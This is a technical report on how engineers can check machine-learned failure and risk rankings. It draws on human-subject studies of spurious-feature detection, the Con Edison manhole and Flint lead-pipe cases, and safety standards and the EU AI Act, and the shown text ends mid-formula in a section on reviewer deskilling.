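In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025), six people read a list of the concepts a model used to tell waterbirds from landbirds, such as "beach", "harbor" and "forest", and marked the ones that seemed spurious. Retraining the model with a method that used these marks raised accuracy on its worst-performing group of pictures from 25.8% to 51.9%. The marks were therefore good enough to be useful, but the study had no group without the list, so it can't show how much the list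 helped.

These cues were easier to notice than the railway background because each was a single thing that a person could see or read by itself, and it obviously wasn't part of the object the model was supposed to recognise. Müller and Klausing make a similar point about isolated features such as watermarks. An explanation of danger has to show the person, the tracks and the scenery together, and the viewer has to infer from the repetition that the scenery mattered. In two of the three studies, the researchers also told people to look for a particular cue or for spurious concepts in general.

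Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the effect of a warning directly. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group knew about the possible cues and the other did not. The median ratings for a classifier that relied on a planted cue were:

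| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, explanations made people less enthusiastic about the classifier, but no group clearly rejected it. Some of this caution was indiscriminate, because people who saw influential training images also gave a sound classifier a median rating of 3. Only the group that was warned and shown concept scores rejected the faulty classifier, and only when the cue was easy to see. Concept scores measure how strongly a model depends on concepts the user names, so a user who doesn't suspect a cue has no reason to test for it.

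### True details that hide a wrong basis

The results of the experiments on pictures may not hold for tables of data, which are closer to an FMEA. Correll and colleagues showed each of 83 online participants eight bar-exam candidates and a model's predictions for them. One group saw the candidate's profile and basic information about who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of three similar candidates.

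All the added information was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They also trusted it more than people with the basic display did. In the basic group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and a smaller share did so in the groups that saw more information. Nobody correctly identified what the model used, and only three people named part of it.

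The experiment shows that accurate but uninformative material can make a bad model more convincing. For example, the display gave the similar candidates' real exam results but not the model's predictions for them, which hid that the model predicted failure for every Black man. An FMEA tool that justifies a rating with similar past failures should therefore also show what the model predicts for them. The experiment doesn't show that SHAP would fail on the exam model, because the researchers deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed it.

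### Which wrong bases an engineer might spot

None of these experiments used a failure ranking, so applying their results to one is an inference. Suppose an explanation names one input as the main reason for a rating on the motor line.

| Named input | Rating | Engineer's likely reaction | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant identifier | Severity | Suspicious | The same clip is as dangerous at any plant |
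| Supplier code | Severity | Suspicious | The supplier's name doesn't change the injury |
| Supplier code | Occurrence | Accepts it | The supplier may have improved its parts since |
| The word "operator" | Severity | Accepts it | The note may say "reported by operator" |
| Cost of the repair | Severity | Accepts it | A dangerous clip can be cheap to replace |
| Number of log entries | Occurrence | Accepts it | One shift may log faults more carefully than another |
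| Presence of an automatic check | Detection | Accepts it | The model may ignore how often the check misses a fault |

A plant identifier at the top of a list resembles the black border because it is a single item plainly unrelated to how badly a clip can hurt someone. A supplier code is harder to judge because it is a poor basis for severity but may be a sound one for occurrence, since some suppliers' parts do fail more often. The other inputs are more dangerous because they sound like reasons an engineer might give.

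An engineer could overlook even a plant identifier in a longer list. An explanation of row A might name "clip", "worker", "fly out" and "press station". She hopes to see the first three, but the fourth is the plant identifier and resembles the railway background. She may also justify its presence, since presses are dangerous machines.

The pattern would be easier to see across many rows. From row A alone, she cannot tell that the model gives nearly every failure at the press station a high severity. If she sorts the table by station, she might notice that a cosmetic scratch there also gets a 9. But real patterns may be less obvious than an exact repetition. Müller and Klausing give the example of images that all come from rural areas or all show sunny weather. In an FMEA, the equivalent might be a model that relies on the writing style of one plant's technicians.

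A general warning may not be enough, since most of Müller and Klausing's participants had one and still didn't object to the background. A specific question would probably work better. A plant could list the inputs that should not affect severity, such as the station, supplier, author and date, and have the engineer check the influence of each. This check would miss any irrelevant input that wasn't on the list.

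Finding a wrong basis also doesn't remove it. When Enouen and Galhotra simply deleted the background concepts that people had marked, accuracy on the worst group of bird pictures fell from 25.8% to 13.9%. Ordinary retraining after the deletion introduced new background concepts, such as bamboo. A severity model retrained without the station's name could likewise switch to the press tool's serial number.

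### What professional assessors might do differently

Most of the participants were students, members of a university pool or crowd workers, and none of the experiments tested professional safety assessors. Expertise could change the results in either direction. Müller notes that train drivers pay much more attention than the novices did to people's actions, body language and apparent state of mind when judging danger. Drivers might therefore object to an AI that mistakes standing for walking. An experienced FMEA engineer might know that "operator" appears in half of the plant's repair notes and ask which meaning the model had picked up.

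But experts can also think of more reasons why an odd input might matter. Someone who has investigated several accidents at presses may find the station's name a more convincing basis for judging severity than a student would. Experts also disagree about the right answer. Müller reports that train drivers differ widely in whether, and why, they consider a scene dangerous.

Most studies of professionals don't test whether they notice that a model relies on the wrong basis. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the last increase was not statistically significant. These results provide little evidence about whether the neurosurgeons would have noticed an AI that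 relied on the type of scanner.

Professional assessors may also have more to work with than the participants in these experiments, who had to judge the AI from what the researchers showed them. Assessors can ask colleagues, request the training data and run the model on altered records. But an assessor will try a different station name in row A's record only if she already suspects that the model relies on the station.

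## Records of risk rankings in use and what practitioners report

Organisations that have acted on a machine-learned ranking for several years can compare it with later outcomes. In New York, the electricity company Con Edison ranked manholes by their risk of fire or explosion. In Flint, Michigan, a model ranked homes by the chance that a lead pipe supplied their water. Both rankings cover physical objects rather than rows in an FMEA, and both predict something closer to an occurrence rating than a severity rating.

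### Manholes in New York

When the insulation on old underground cables breaks down, a manhole can smoke, catch fire or explode. Con Edison began a programme of manhole inspections in 2004 and worked with university researchers to rank manholes by risk, so that it could decide where to send its crews first. One of the researchers, Cynthia Rudin, later argued for using interpretable models rather than explaining opaque ones. According to the abstract of *A process for predicting manhole events in Manhattan*, the company was already using the ranking to help prioritise repairs.

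*Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012) describes data that nobody had collected for prediction, including cable records, inspection reports and the tickets that dispatchers typed during emergencies. Dispatchers had written "service box" in at least 38 ways, and the first attempt to match cables to manholes worked for only about half of the cable records. The tickets' trouble codes also differed from experts' judgement of how serious an event was, so the team used a program to classify the tickets from their text. The ranking model was therefore trained on outcomes that came partly from that program.

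The score is a weighted sum of facts about the manhole, such as its number of past serious events and its number of cables from the 1930s. To choose the weights, the algorithm minimises

R = Σₖ [ Σᵢ exp(−(f(xᵢ) − f(xₖ))) ]ᵖ

where f is the score, i runs over manholes that had a serious event in the following year, and k runs over manholes that did not. The penalty grows when a quiet manhole outscores one that had an event. A large p makes the quiet manholes near the top of the list count most, because those are the ones that waste inspections.

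Engineers could look up a "report card" for any manhole. Before the tool existed, compiling a less complete case study took days. *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City* (Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues, 2014) includes the report card for a service box in Chinatown. It lists 14 tickets since 1996, five inspections, and cables installed between 1931 and 2004. The box was the source of the trouble in ten of the tickets, so an engineer can easily see why it ranks high. But the printed example contains no weights, so an engineer can check the input facts but not how much each one counted.

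Reviewing the top of the list also catches some data errors. If a program wrongly links a few extra failures to one cable, that cable rises to the top, where somebody is likely to examine it. Wrongly omitted failures are harder to find. The program discarded a ticket's location when its street address was more than 200 metres from the manhole it named, so a manhole could rank low because its tickets were missing. Engineers have little reason to read the report card of a manhole near the bottom.

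The team found two wrong bases for the rankings. One was the share of neutral cables, which carry no current in normal use. Crews often installed extra neutral cables after a serious event, and the cable records showed only the current state of each manhole. A high share of neutral cables was therefore a sign of a past event and not necessarily of a future one, so the team left these cables out. An engineer who saw "neutral cables" in an explanation might well have accepted it, since cables are what fail.

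The other problem was that some databases didn't make clear which time zone their timestamps used, so the consequences of a failure could appear to come before it. Some models learned to detect those consequences and made perfect predictions.

### Testing a list on later failures

A blind test would expose the timestamp error, because the model has to make its ranking before next year's failures have had any consequences. The researchers fix the list on a set date, and the company later counts how many failures occurred near the top, which doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

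Con Edison tested a risk ranking of 27,212 manholes in the Bronx, which the researchers had made using data from before mid-2008. Eighteen manholes had a serious event in 2009, and eight of them were in the top tenth of the list. A random order would have put about two there, and the chance of it putting eight or more there is about 1 in 6,000.

The next tenth contained only two events, which is no better than random. The test is therefore good evidence that the highest-ranked group was more dangerous than the rest, but not that the manhole ranked 3,000th was more dangerous than the one ranked 5,000th. With only 18 events, the 95% confidence interval for the share of events in the top tenth runs from about 22% to 69%.

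A blind test also can't validate an individual rank, since only 8 of the 2,721 manholes in the top tenth (0.3%) had a serious event that year.

The published Bronx result does not show that the company needed a learned model. Steve Ierome, a Con Edison engineer, had suggested at the start that past trouble at a manhole predicts future trouble, and past events were among the model's most important inputs. A list sorted by the number of past tickets might have done nearly as well, and anyone could have understood it. Scoring that list and the model's ranking on the same 18 events would have been a useful comparison.

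Con Edison had more failures to learn from when it ranked its feeders, the main cables that carry power from substations. By 2008, more than 60% of feeder failures occurred in the 15% of feeders ranked most at risk, up from less than 30% in 2005. Fewer than 1% of failures occurred in the 25% ranked least at risk. Operators saw this ranking alongside a separate calculation of which failure would have the worst consequences, and decided how to weigh the two.

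FMEA teams could also use the method for occurrence ratings. The motor plant could record its ratings in January and compare them with the number of loose clips and dry bearings it counts in December. This would not test the severity ratings, because counting loose clips doesn't measure how badly a loose clip can injure someone.

The test is much weaker when failures are rare. Suppose a plant has two serious failures a year and its list is as good as the Bronx one, so each failure has a 44% chance of being in the top tenth. Both failures would still fall outside the top tenth 31% of the time, while a random list would have at least one of them in its top tenth 19% of the time. The plant could therefore easily misjudge a list from one year's results.

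Con Edison's researchers partly avoided this problem by also training on less serious events, such as smoking manholes and burnt cables, which have the same cause as fires and explosions. This improved the predictions of serious events in their blind tests. The motor plant could similarly count half-seated clips instead of waiting for injuries. The method fails when a catastrophe has a different cause from the minor faults, for example, when a loss of air pressure disables both the grease pump and the check for a dry bearing.

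A new design has no failures yet against which to check a model's ranking. The closest substitute is to train the model on all earlier products except one, then compare its ranking for that product with the failures that occurred. This is a harder test than withholding random rows of data, but it still relies on the new design failing in much the same ways as the old ones.

### When repairs change the record

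If a company repairs the highest-ranked items first and the repairs work, those items fail less often and the ranking looks less accurate than it was. Suppose 100 manholes each have a 10% chance of an event and another 900 each have a 1% chance. A perfect ranking puts the 100 at the top, where they account for 10 of the 19 expected events, or 53%. If crews repair those 100 and prevent 80% of their events, they account for 2 of the remaining 11 expected events, or 18%.

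Retraining can turn this into a real error. If the motor plant replaces the nozzle in row B and has no dry bearings the following year, a model trained on that year's data may learn that this kind of nozzle is safe. It would then give a low occurrence rating to the same kind of nozzle on a line where nobody has replaced it. Rudin and colleagues had a similar problem with transformers, which Con Edison replaced at any sign of trouble, so nobody could tell which ones would have failed. They recommend recording a component's properties before replacing it.

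Rudin and colleagues could not leave dangerous manholes unrepaired as an experiment, so they compared repaired manholes with similar ones that had not had the repair. They estimate that urgent repairs reduced events by 25% among the 5,000 manholes ranked most vulnerable. However, they could match manholes only on recorded facts. Inspectors order an urgent repair because they have found something wrong, so the repaired manholes may have been in worse condition than their matches. If so, the true benefit was larger.

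They also report that a manhole's yearly chance of a serious event fell from 1.58% to 0.74% after crews fitted a vented cover, which lets gas escape. The comparison uses the same manholes before and after the change. If crews tended to choose manholes that had just had a bad year, some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

The same approach can reveal maintenance that doesn't work. Con Edison used to apply high voltage to feeders so that weak parts would fail during a test and not in service. Rudin and colleagues compared the tested feeders with untested ones that the company had scored as equally risky, and found that feeders given the direct-current version of the test did no better than the untested ones. Con Edison has since switched to a modified test that does work better than no testing.

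### Lead pipes in Flint

Flint changed its water source in 2014 without treating the new water properly, and lead leached from the service lines that connect homes to the mains. The city's records of which homes had lead lines were incomplete and often wrong. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that estimates the probability that a home's line contains lead or galvanised steel. Its inputs include the home's age, value and location, the old records, and the results of earlier digs. A crew can check any of these predictions by digging, but cannot check a forecast of a manhole fire that way.

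The model was right about 91.6% of 1,606 withheld homes. Calling every line hazardous would have been right for about 77% of them. The model missed 3% of the hazardous lines and wrongly flagged 27% of the safe ones. One passage in the paper swaps these two error rates, but only the version given here fits the paper's other figures.

The first homes excavated were unrepresentative of the city because officials had chosen them partly for the high lead levels in their water. Of the first 171 excavations, 165 found lead in the public part of the line. In late 2016, the researchers estimated that Flint needed between 20,600 and 37,100 replacements. They recognised that the first homes were "cherry-picked" and persuaded the city to use a cheaper inspection method, in which a truck-mounted water jet and vacuum hose expose the pipe. It cost as little as $250 a home, compared with at least $2,500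 for an excavation, so the researchers could afford to inspect homes chosen at random. The model influenced these inspections more than it influenced which lines the city replaced.

In 2018, the city hired the engineering firm AECOM, which set its own priorities. Crews explored 10,531 properties by mid-December and found lead pipes to replace at 1,567 (15%), according to a report in The Atlantic quoted in WaterWorld's *Lead Pipes and Machine Learning*. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) compares the predictions from before 2018 with what crews found in the five voting precincts where they dug most.

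| Precinct | Excavations in 2018 | Predicted share hazardous | Actual share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 417 | 14% | 0% |
| 10 | 346 | 20% | 3% |
| 48 | 318 | 35% | 35% |
| 22 | 267 | 5% | 0% |
| 9 | 217 | 23% | 5% |

The firm dug at only 74 homes in the five precincts with the highest predictions (84% to 93%), and nearly all of those homes had hazardous lines.

The firm departed from the ranking and so tested the part of it that crews would normally reach last. The order held up well, since precincts with higher predictions had at least as much lead as those with lower ones, but the probabilities were too high. For the five precincts in the table, the model predicted about 300 hazardous lines and crews found about 130. A city that followed the list from the top would have discovered this overestimate much later.

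Webb and colleagues have an interest in the comparison because they developed the model and two of them founded a company, BlueConduit, to sell it. The comparison was also not a randomised experiment. But the excavation records are public, and the results improved when the city returned to the model in 2019 after legal action by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. *MLive: Flint progress with BlueConduit*, the company's summary of a local news story, gives a hit rate that year of 64% for homes on the priority list and 3% for others.

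Webb and colleagues calculate the cost of replacing N lines when a share r of excavations finds one:

cost = 5,000 × N + 3,000 × N × (1/r − 1)

The city pays contractors $5,000 for a replacement and $3,000 for a dig that finds a safe pipe. If 15% of digs find a pipe that needs replacing, the average cost per replaced line is $22,000. If 64% do, it is about $6,700.

The city makes this saving only if it stops before checking every home. If it checks them all, it pays for the same digs in any order, and the ranking only determines how soon crews remove the lead. Karen Weaver, the mayor at the time, later said that the city had not wanted to miss anyone. BlueConduit's figures imply that in 2019 crews checked about 1,700 low-ranked homes that were not on the priority list and found about 50 hazardous lines.

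It is unclear how much AECOM's engineers knew about the ranking. Webb and colleagues say that the firm had the precinct predictions, while its project lead told council members that the researchers had offered only a "heat map" of likely locations. Residents complained that crews replaced their neighbours' pipes and left theirs in the ground. NRDC's *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains* describes a later public map of the known or likely pipe material at each home. A resident can learn from a map like this why his home is low on the list, but he may still think the wait is unfair.

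The replacement programme finished in 2026 (Carmody, *The decade long effort to replace Flint's lead service lines is complete*, 2026). According to NBC Palm Springs' *Flint Replaces All Active Lead Water Lines After Decade-Long Effort* (2026), crews excavated nearly 32,000 addresses, replaced more than 11,000 lead lines and capped nearly 1,400. The lead-line count is far below the 2016 estimate, though the two are not fully comparable because about a third of Flint's homes were empty and the researchers were unsure how many of those to include. An estimate based on the first excavations was also likely to be too high. With results for nearly every address, researchers could now score the whole ranking, including the homes at the bottom.

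### What practitioners say they want

Interviews and questionnaires mostly record whether people would use a prediction and what they would like to see alongside it. In *Development and Usability Evaluation of VulcanH, a CMMS Prototype*, Robatto Simard, Gamache and Doyon-Poulin (2024) tested maintenance-planning software for underground mining vehicles with nine maintenance experts from five mines in eastern Canada. The experts were willing to rely on its failure predictions as long as it gave suitable explanations, and preferred graphs that covered the full range of the data.

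The researchers measured this with the Reliance Intentions Scale, ten questions about whether a person intends to let an automated system do its task. A high score could come from an expert who can tell good predictions from bad ones, or from one who finds the graphs reassuring. To distinguish the two, the study would need to include some wrong predictions and count how many the experts rejected. There is reason for caution because, in the controlled experiments described earlier, explanations sometimes raised people's confidence without improving their answers.

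EXPLAIN was a 2022–2025 project on explainable AI for industries such as chemicals, paper and metals, with 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. It worked mainly on post-hoc explanations. The project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, reports that developers treat a model and its explanation as separate things but operators often don't. An operator may therefore judge a prediction by how sensible its explanation looks. The guidebook recommends evaluating the two separately.

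It also recommends explanations that match how users already think about the process, to improve trust and decisions. Such explanations should be easier to check against what an operator knows, but they could also be more plausible without being more faithful to the model.

The guidebook proposes that domain experts review a trained model's reasoning for misleading patterns. Con Edison's engineers did something similar, and their clearest successes involved the data. The researchers could not at first read the dispatchers' tickets and did not trust them, but Ierome's theory that the tickets could be used to predict serious events proved correct. Engineers who reviewed the results usually suggested changes to the data sources and to how the researchers cleaned the data. They could do this because they knew what a ticket, a cable record or a repair meant in practice.

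## What safety standards and AI rules require

Customers, auditors and regulators can ask a company how it decided which failures to act on, but what they can require depends on where the company uses AI. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes a model that detects obstacles ahead of a driverless regional train. If the model misses a person on the track, the train may not brake. A failure-ranking tool, by contrast, runs on an engineer's computer and is not part of the product. If it ranks a weak solder joint too low, the joint can hurt somebody only if the design team, the testers and the inspectors also overlook it.

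Most of the recent texts on AI and safety cover AI inside the product, and many of their clauses don't apply to an offline ranking tool. The older rules on FMEA records and software tools apply more directly.

### What an FMEA team has to record

Under the IEC's FMEA standard, a team should document the scope of its analysis, its assumptions and its sources of information. The AIAG-VDA handbook is more specific. Its form lists the team members, and each row records the failure chain, the existing controls, the three ratings and the Action Priority. If the team decides to act, it adds the person responsible, a target date, the status and, once the action is complete, a reference to evidence of what was done. The handbook also recommends including the rating tables and the prioritisation method in the final report.

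An auditor can use these records to check many of the input facts and the rule that determines the order. But the records point to evidence for the action, not for the original rating. A team can fill in every column for row B without recording which log entries led to the occurrence rating of 6, or whether a person or a model chose it.

If a model wrongly changes a rating from High to Low, the team also no longer has to write down a justification for leaving its controls as they are.

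A company can fill this gap by adding columns for the model's version, the records it received, its original rating, and the engineer who accepted or changed it. If a version later proves faulty, the company can find every rating that came from it.

### How ISO 26262 classifies a ranking tool

Part 8 of ISO 26262 sets out how vehicle developers decide whether a software tool needs qualification, meaning evidence that they can trust it for its task. Itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)* explains that the procedure covers analysis tools as well as compilers, but that not every tool needs qualification. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* lists misleading safety analysis results among the risks of unqualified tools.

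Rows A and B fall outside the standard, which covers hazards from a vehicle's electronics, not injuries to workers who build its motors. Suppose instead that the motors go into power steering, and the company uses a model to rate failures in the steering electronics. One failure mode, a solder joint that cracks under vibration and cuts off the torque sensor, has a severity rating of 10 and a detection rating of 4. The correct occurrence rating is 5, which makes the row High, but the model predicts 3, which makes it Low.

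The company first determines the tool's impact, which is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into the product nor leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise. A wrong rating from the model can leave a weak solder joint in the design, so the impact is TI2. TI1 would be defensible if the tool were used only to set the agenda for a meeting in which the team rated every row itself.

Next, the company judges how likely it is to prevent or detect such an error. Siemens summarises the levels as high confidence (TD1), medium confidence (TD2) and all other cases (TD3). The two answers together determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

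| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool needs qualification at TCL2 or TCL3 but not at TCL1. If a tool can affect safety, its level depends entirely on how well people or other checks catch its errors. The same model can get different levels for different tasks. The classifications below are illustrative, and an assessor might disagree with some of them.

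| Use of the tool | What could catch an error | Detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies ratings that the team entered | The same formula in a spreadsheet | TD1 | TCL1 |
| Proposes a severity and quotes the recorded effect | Comparing the effect with the published criteria | TD1 or TD2 | TCL1 or TCL2 |
| Predicts occurrence from a long repair log | Reading the cited entries and searching for others | TD2 | TCL2 |
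| Predicts occurrence for a new design | Later tests, if they happen to reveal the failure | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Writes the list of failure modes | A separate list, if the team makes one | TD3 without the list | TCL3 |

A company therefore cannot justify TD1 just by saying that an engineer reviews the output. In the experiments described earlier, factory workers with heatmaps caught nearly all of an AI's errors, while people who read written explanations of visual puzzles missed most errors, even though both groups reviewed the output. ISO 26262 gives no percentages for "high" and "medium", so a company has to argue from evidence about its own task.

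The procedure applies only if the company relies on the tool for work that the standard requires and nobody examines or verifies the relevant output. A company could skip the evaluation by claiming that its engineers look at every row. That claim is reasonable for the multiplication but weak for the new design, where engineers can read a predicted occurrence rating but have no failure record to check it against.

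For tools that need qualification, the standard lists four methods: confidence from earlier use, an assessment of how the developer built the tool, validation of the tool itself, and development according to a safety standard. At TCL3 and the two highest integrity levels, ASIL C and D, it favours the last two. Each method is awkward for a learned ranking:

- Earlier use counts only if the company recorded the tool's malfunctions, and a rating that is one point too low rarely gets noticed. Retraining the model also creates a new version with no history.
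- An assessment of the development process requires access that the supplier of a commercial language model may not give.
- Validation requires correct answers, which are available for the multiplication but not for a forecast. A company could test severity ratings on rows where several independent teams agreed.
- Few suppliers of general-purpose models develop them to a functional-safety standard.

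### Tool rules in other industries

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, sorts offline tools into classes by their effect on software. Class T1 covers tools that can't affect the executable code, such as text editors. T2 covers tools for testing or verifying a design, which can miss a defect but not create one. T3 covers tools whose output contributes directly or indirectly to the code, such as compilers. A ranking tool fits T2 best. The company using it must document how the tool behaves and assess how much it relies on the tool, but only T3 tools need evidence that they conform to their specification. A wrong ranking could do as much harm as a faulty compiler, but the requirements for ranking tools are lower because the standard classifies tools by their relation to code.

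Aircraft software developers use DO-330, which has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the most demanding) to TQL-5. If nobody verifies a tool's output, the tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the software standard DO-178C requires. A tool that could only fail to detect an error normally gets TQL-5. For the two most critical classes of software, the level rises to TQL-4 if the company uses the tool's results to justify skipping other checks. This distinction is relevant to rankings because a company that stops analysing rows marked Low is using the model's output to justify skipping work. However, aircraft makers carry out FMEA under separate safety-assessment guidelines, so DO-178C does not itself require anyone to qualify a ranking tool.

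Railway engineers may soon get more specific guidance on AI. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to the European standard for railway software, is meant to clarify how the AI provisions apply to support tools. It went out for comment in April 2026, and publication is planned for April 2027.

### What AI safety texts ask of explanations

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI that helps engineers design safety functions. Under IEC 61508, engineers should first try to make the design inherently safe, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings to users. TR 5469 covers only the protective devices, so it leaves out inherently safe design, where FMEA is most useful. It applies to AI that helps develop a light curtain to stop the press in row A, but it offers no method for AI that helps decide whether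 to redesign the clip so that it can't fly out.

The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the same text under the title *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people understand. A plausible but false explanation could meet that definition. Elsewhere, the text notes that a system's account of its decisions may be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete. It recommends considering whether explanations are correct, complete and reproducible as well as understandable.

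The text does not require explanations for every system, because its drafters considered that impractical. They regard heatmaps of a network's internal activity as useful for understanding its decisions but not enough to justify its safety, since the unexplained parts could undermine the conclusion. They also caution that decision trees, often considered readable, can become too complex to understand in real applications. As an alternative, they mention that a person could extract knowledge from a model and program it as ordinary software, which engineers can check by established methods. For row B, that could mean turning a learned link between cleaning intervals and blockages into a written rule.

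A successor, TS 22440, is meant to turn this kind of description into requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will cover AI that engineers use to design, develop and verify safety functions. Part 1 also has an annex on AI-based software tools, so it is the text most likely to apply to ranking tools. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain examples.

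ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, known as PAS 8800, covers AI in the vehicle and the tools that support it. It helps developers build an assurance argument, a structured case that the system is safe enough. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that it sets no AI safety requirements that developers must meet. In their own train project, a lack of explainability was one of many concerns that needed evidence. They consider existing methods adequate for addressing that concern, but they could not demonstrate that they had resolved the gap between synthetic and real training data, which a good explanation would not have closed.

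ISO 21448, a vehicle standard on hazards that arise without any fault in the system, comes closer to addressing the press-station problem. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports that the standard recommends analysing whether a learned model relies on relevant data or on artefacts. Developers can make this a pass-or-fail test. For a ranking tool, a company could change the station's name and reject any model whose severity ratings change as a result.

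The specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes explainability methods for different users and stages of development. It can help a company choose a method, but it doesn't establish that the method's explanations are faithful to a particular model.

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes explanations for developers and investigators from those for people who use the system in operation. Users should be able to judge from the explanation whether the AI's decision or action is appropriate. An explanation that links a rating to the relevant log entries might allow this, but one that only lists the most important inputs might not.

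Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in AI or certification from Germany, Austria and Switzerland in early 2024. The experts found explanations useful for checking whether a model is plausible, discovering biases and errors, and understanding the data. They saw little potential for using explanations to assure safety, because certification requires comprehensive and correct information. Some used SHAP because it is easy to apply, despite knowing its weaknesses. The researchers recruited the experts from their own networks, so the interviews can't show how common these views are.

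*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by engineers at the train maker Alstom, takes the stricter position that using a model that is interpretable by design is currently the only safe way to guarantee a trustworthy explanation. Under this position, a company could not rely on SHAP for safety evidence but could still use it to look for problems.

### Whether a ranking tool is high-risk under the AI Act

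The EU AI Act is binding law. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that explains its output. Article 14 requires the design to let people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and override it.

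These requirements would address several problems with automated rankings, but neither article sets a minimum for how many errors the overseers must catch. The requirements also apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems that are regulated products, or safety components of such products, when the product needs a third-party safety assessment.

The EU changed the relevant rules in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that a component now counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks. An offline FMEA ranking tool is probably not high-risk on this basis. Its purpose could be described in the same words, but it stays on the engineer's computer when the car leaves the factory, so it is not a component of the steering system. A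 model in the steering unit that detects a failed torque sensor is much more likely to count as a safety component.

Even for that model, Articles 13 and 14 would not apply directly. The Act leaves cars, trains and aircraft mainly to their own sector laws, and the 2026 amendments did the same for machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says that a manufacturer should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act for an AI safety component in a machine. Steptoe adds that the Commission must write relevant AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply from August 2028. For aviation, EU law now requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain rules for AI safety components.

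A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list does not include ranking failures in a product, but it does include safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. A European utility that ranked manholes as Con Edison did would need legal advice on whether its ranking qualified, especially if crews relied on it to prevent explosions. The list also includes certain systems for evaluating workers or assigning their tasks. If the motor plant's model used operators' names to predict assembly errors and managers used the results to judge those operators, the plant could fall under the Act even though the tool began as an FMEA aid.

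The texts also differ in how binding they are. ISO and IEC standards usually become compulsory through a contract, a customer's demand or a law that refers to them.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Effect | Applies to an offline ranking tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262-8, tool clause | Published 2018 | Requires an evaluation from companies claiming compliance | Yes, for vehicle electronics |
| TR 5469 | Published January 2024 | Describes | Partly |
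| TS 22440 | In development; comments on the draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026 | Part 1 would set requirements | Probably, if the scope stays the same |
| PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | Gives a framework for AI in vehicles | Not directly |
| TS 6254 | Published 2025 | Describes methods | Only as a reference |
| EASA concept paper | Issued 2024; EASA put a rule proposal out for consultation in November 2025 | Recommends | Not unless it is part of a regulated aviation activity |
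| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | In force, but high-risk rules apply from December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (products) | Binds | Probably not |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by then. Companies that follow such standards are legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. Until the others are ready, even a company whose tool is clearly high-risk has no harmonised standard for how good an explanation must be.

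### The competence shadow

Standards mostly concern whether a tool's output is correct. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that the output can also reduce what engineers find for themselves. The paper describes four ways this might happen when AI produces the first draft of a safety analysis, and assigns a number to each.

| Mechanism | Example on the motor line | Share of ability that remains |
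|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The draft lists mechanical faults, so the team thinks of more mechanical faults | 0.8 |
| Attention | The team spends most of its time checking rows that are already there | 0.3 |
| Confidence | An engineer thinks of a new failure but drops it because the AI didn't list it | 0.7 |
| Time | Managers cut the analysis from 40 hours to 24 | 0.6 |

Multiplied together, these leave a reviewer with about 10% of her usual ability to find failures that the AI missed. If the AI finds a share a of all failures and a person working alone finds a share h, the expected result for one reviewer is

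share found = a + (1 − a) × 0.10 × h

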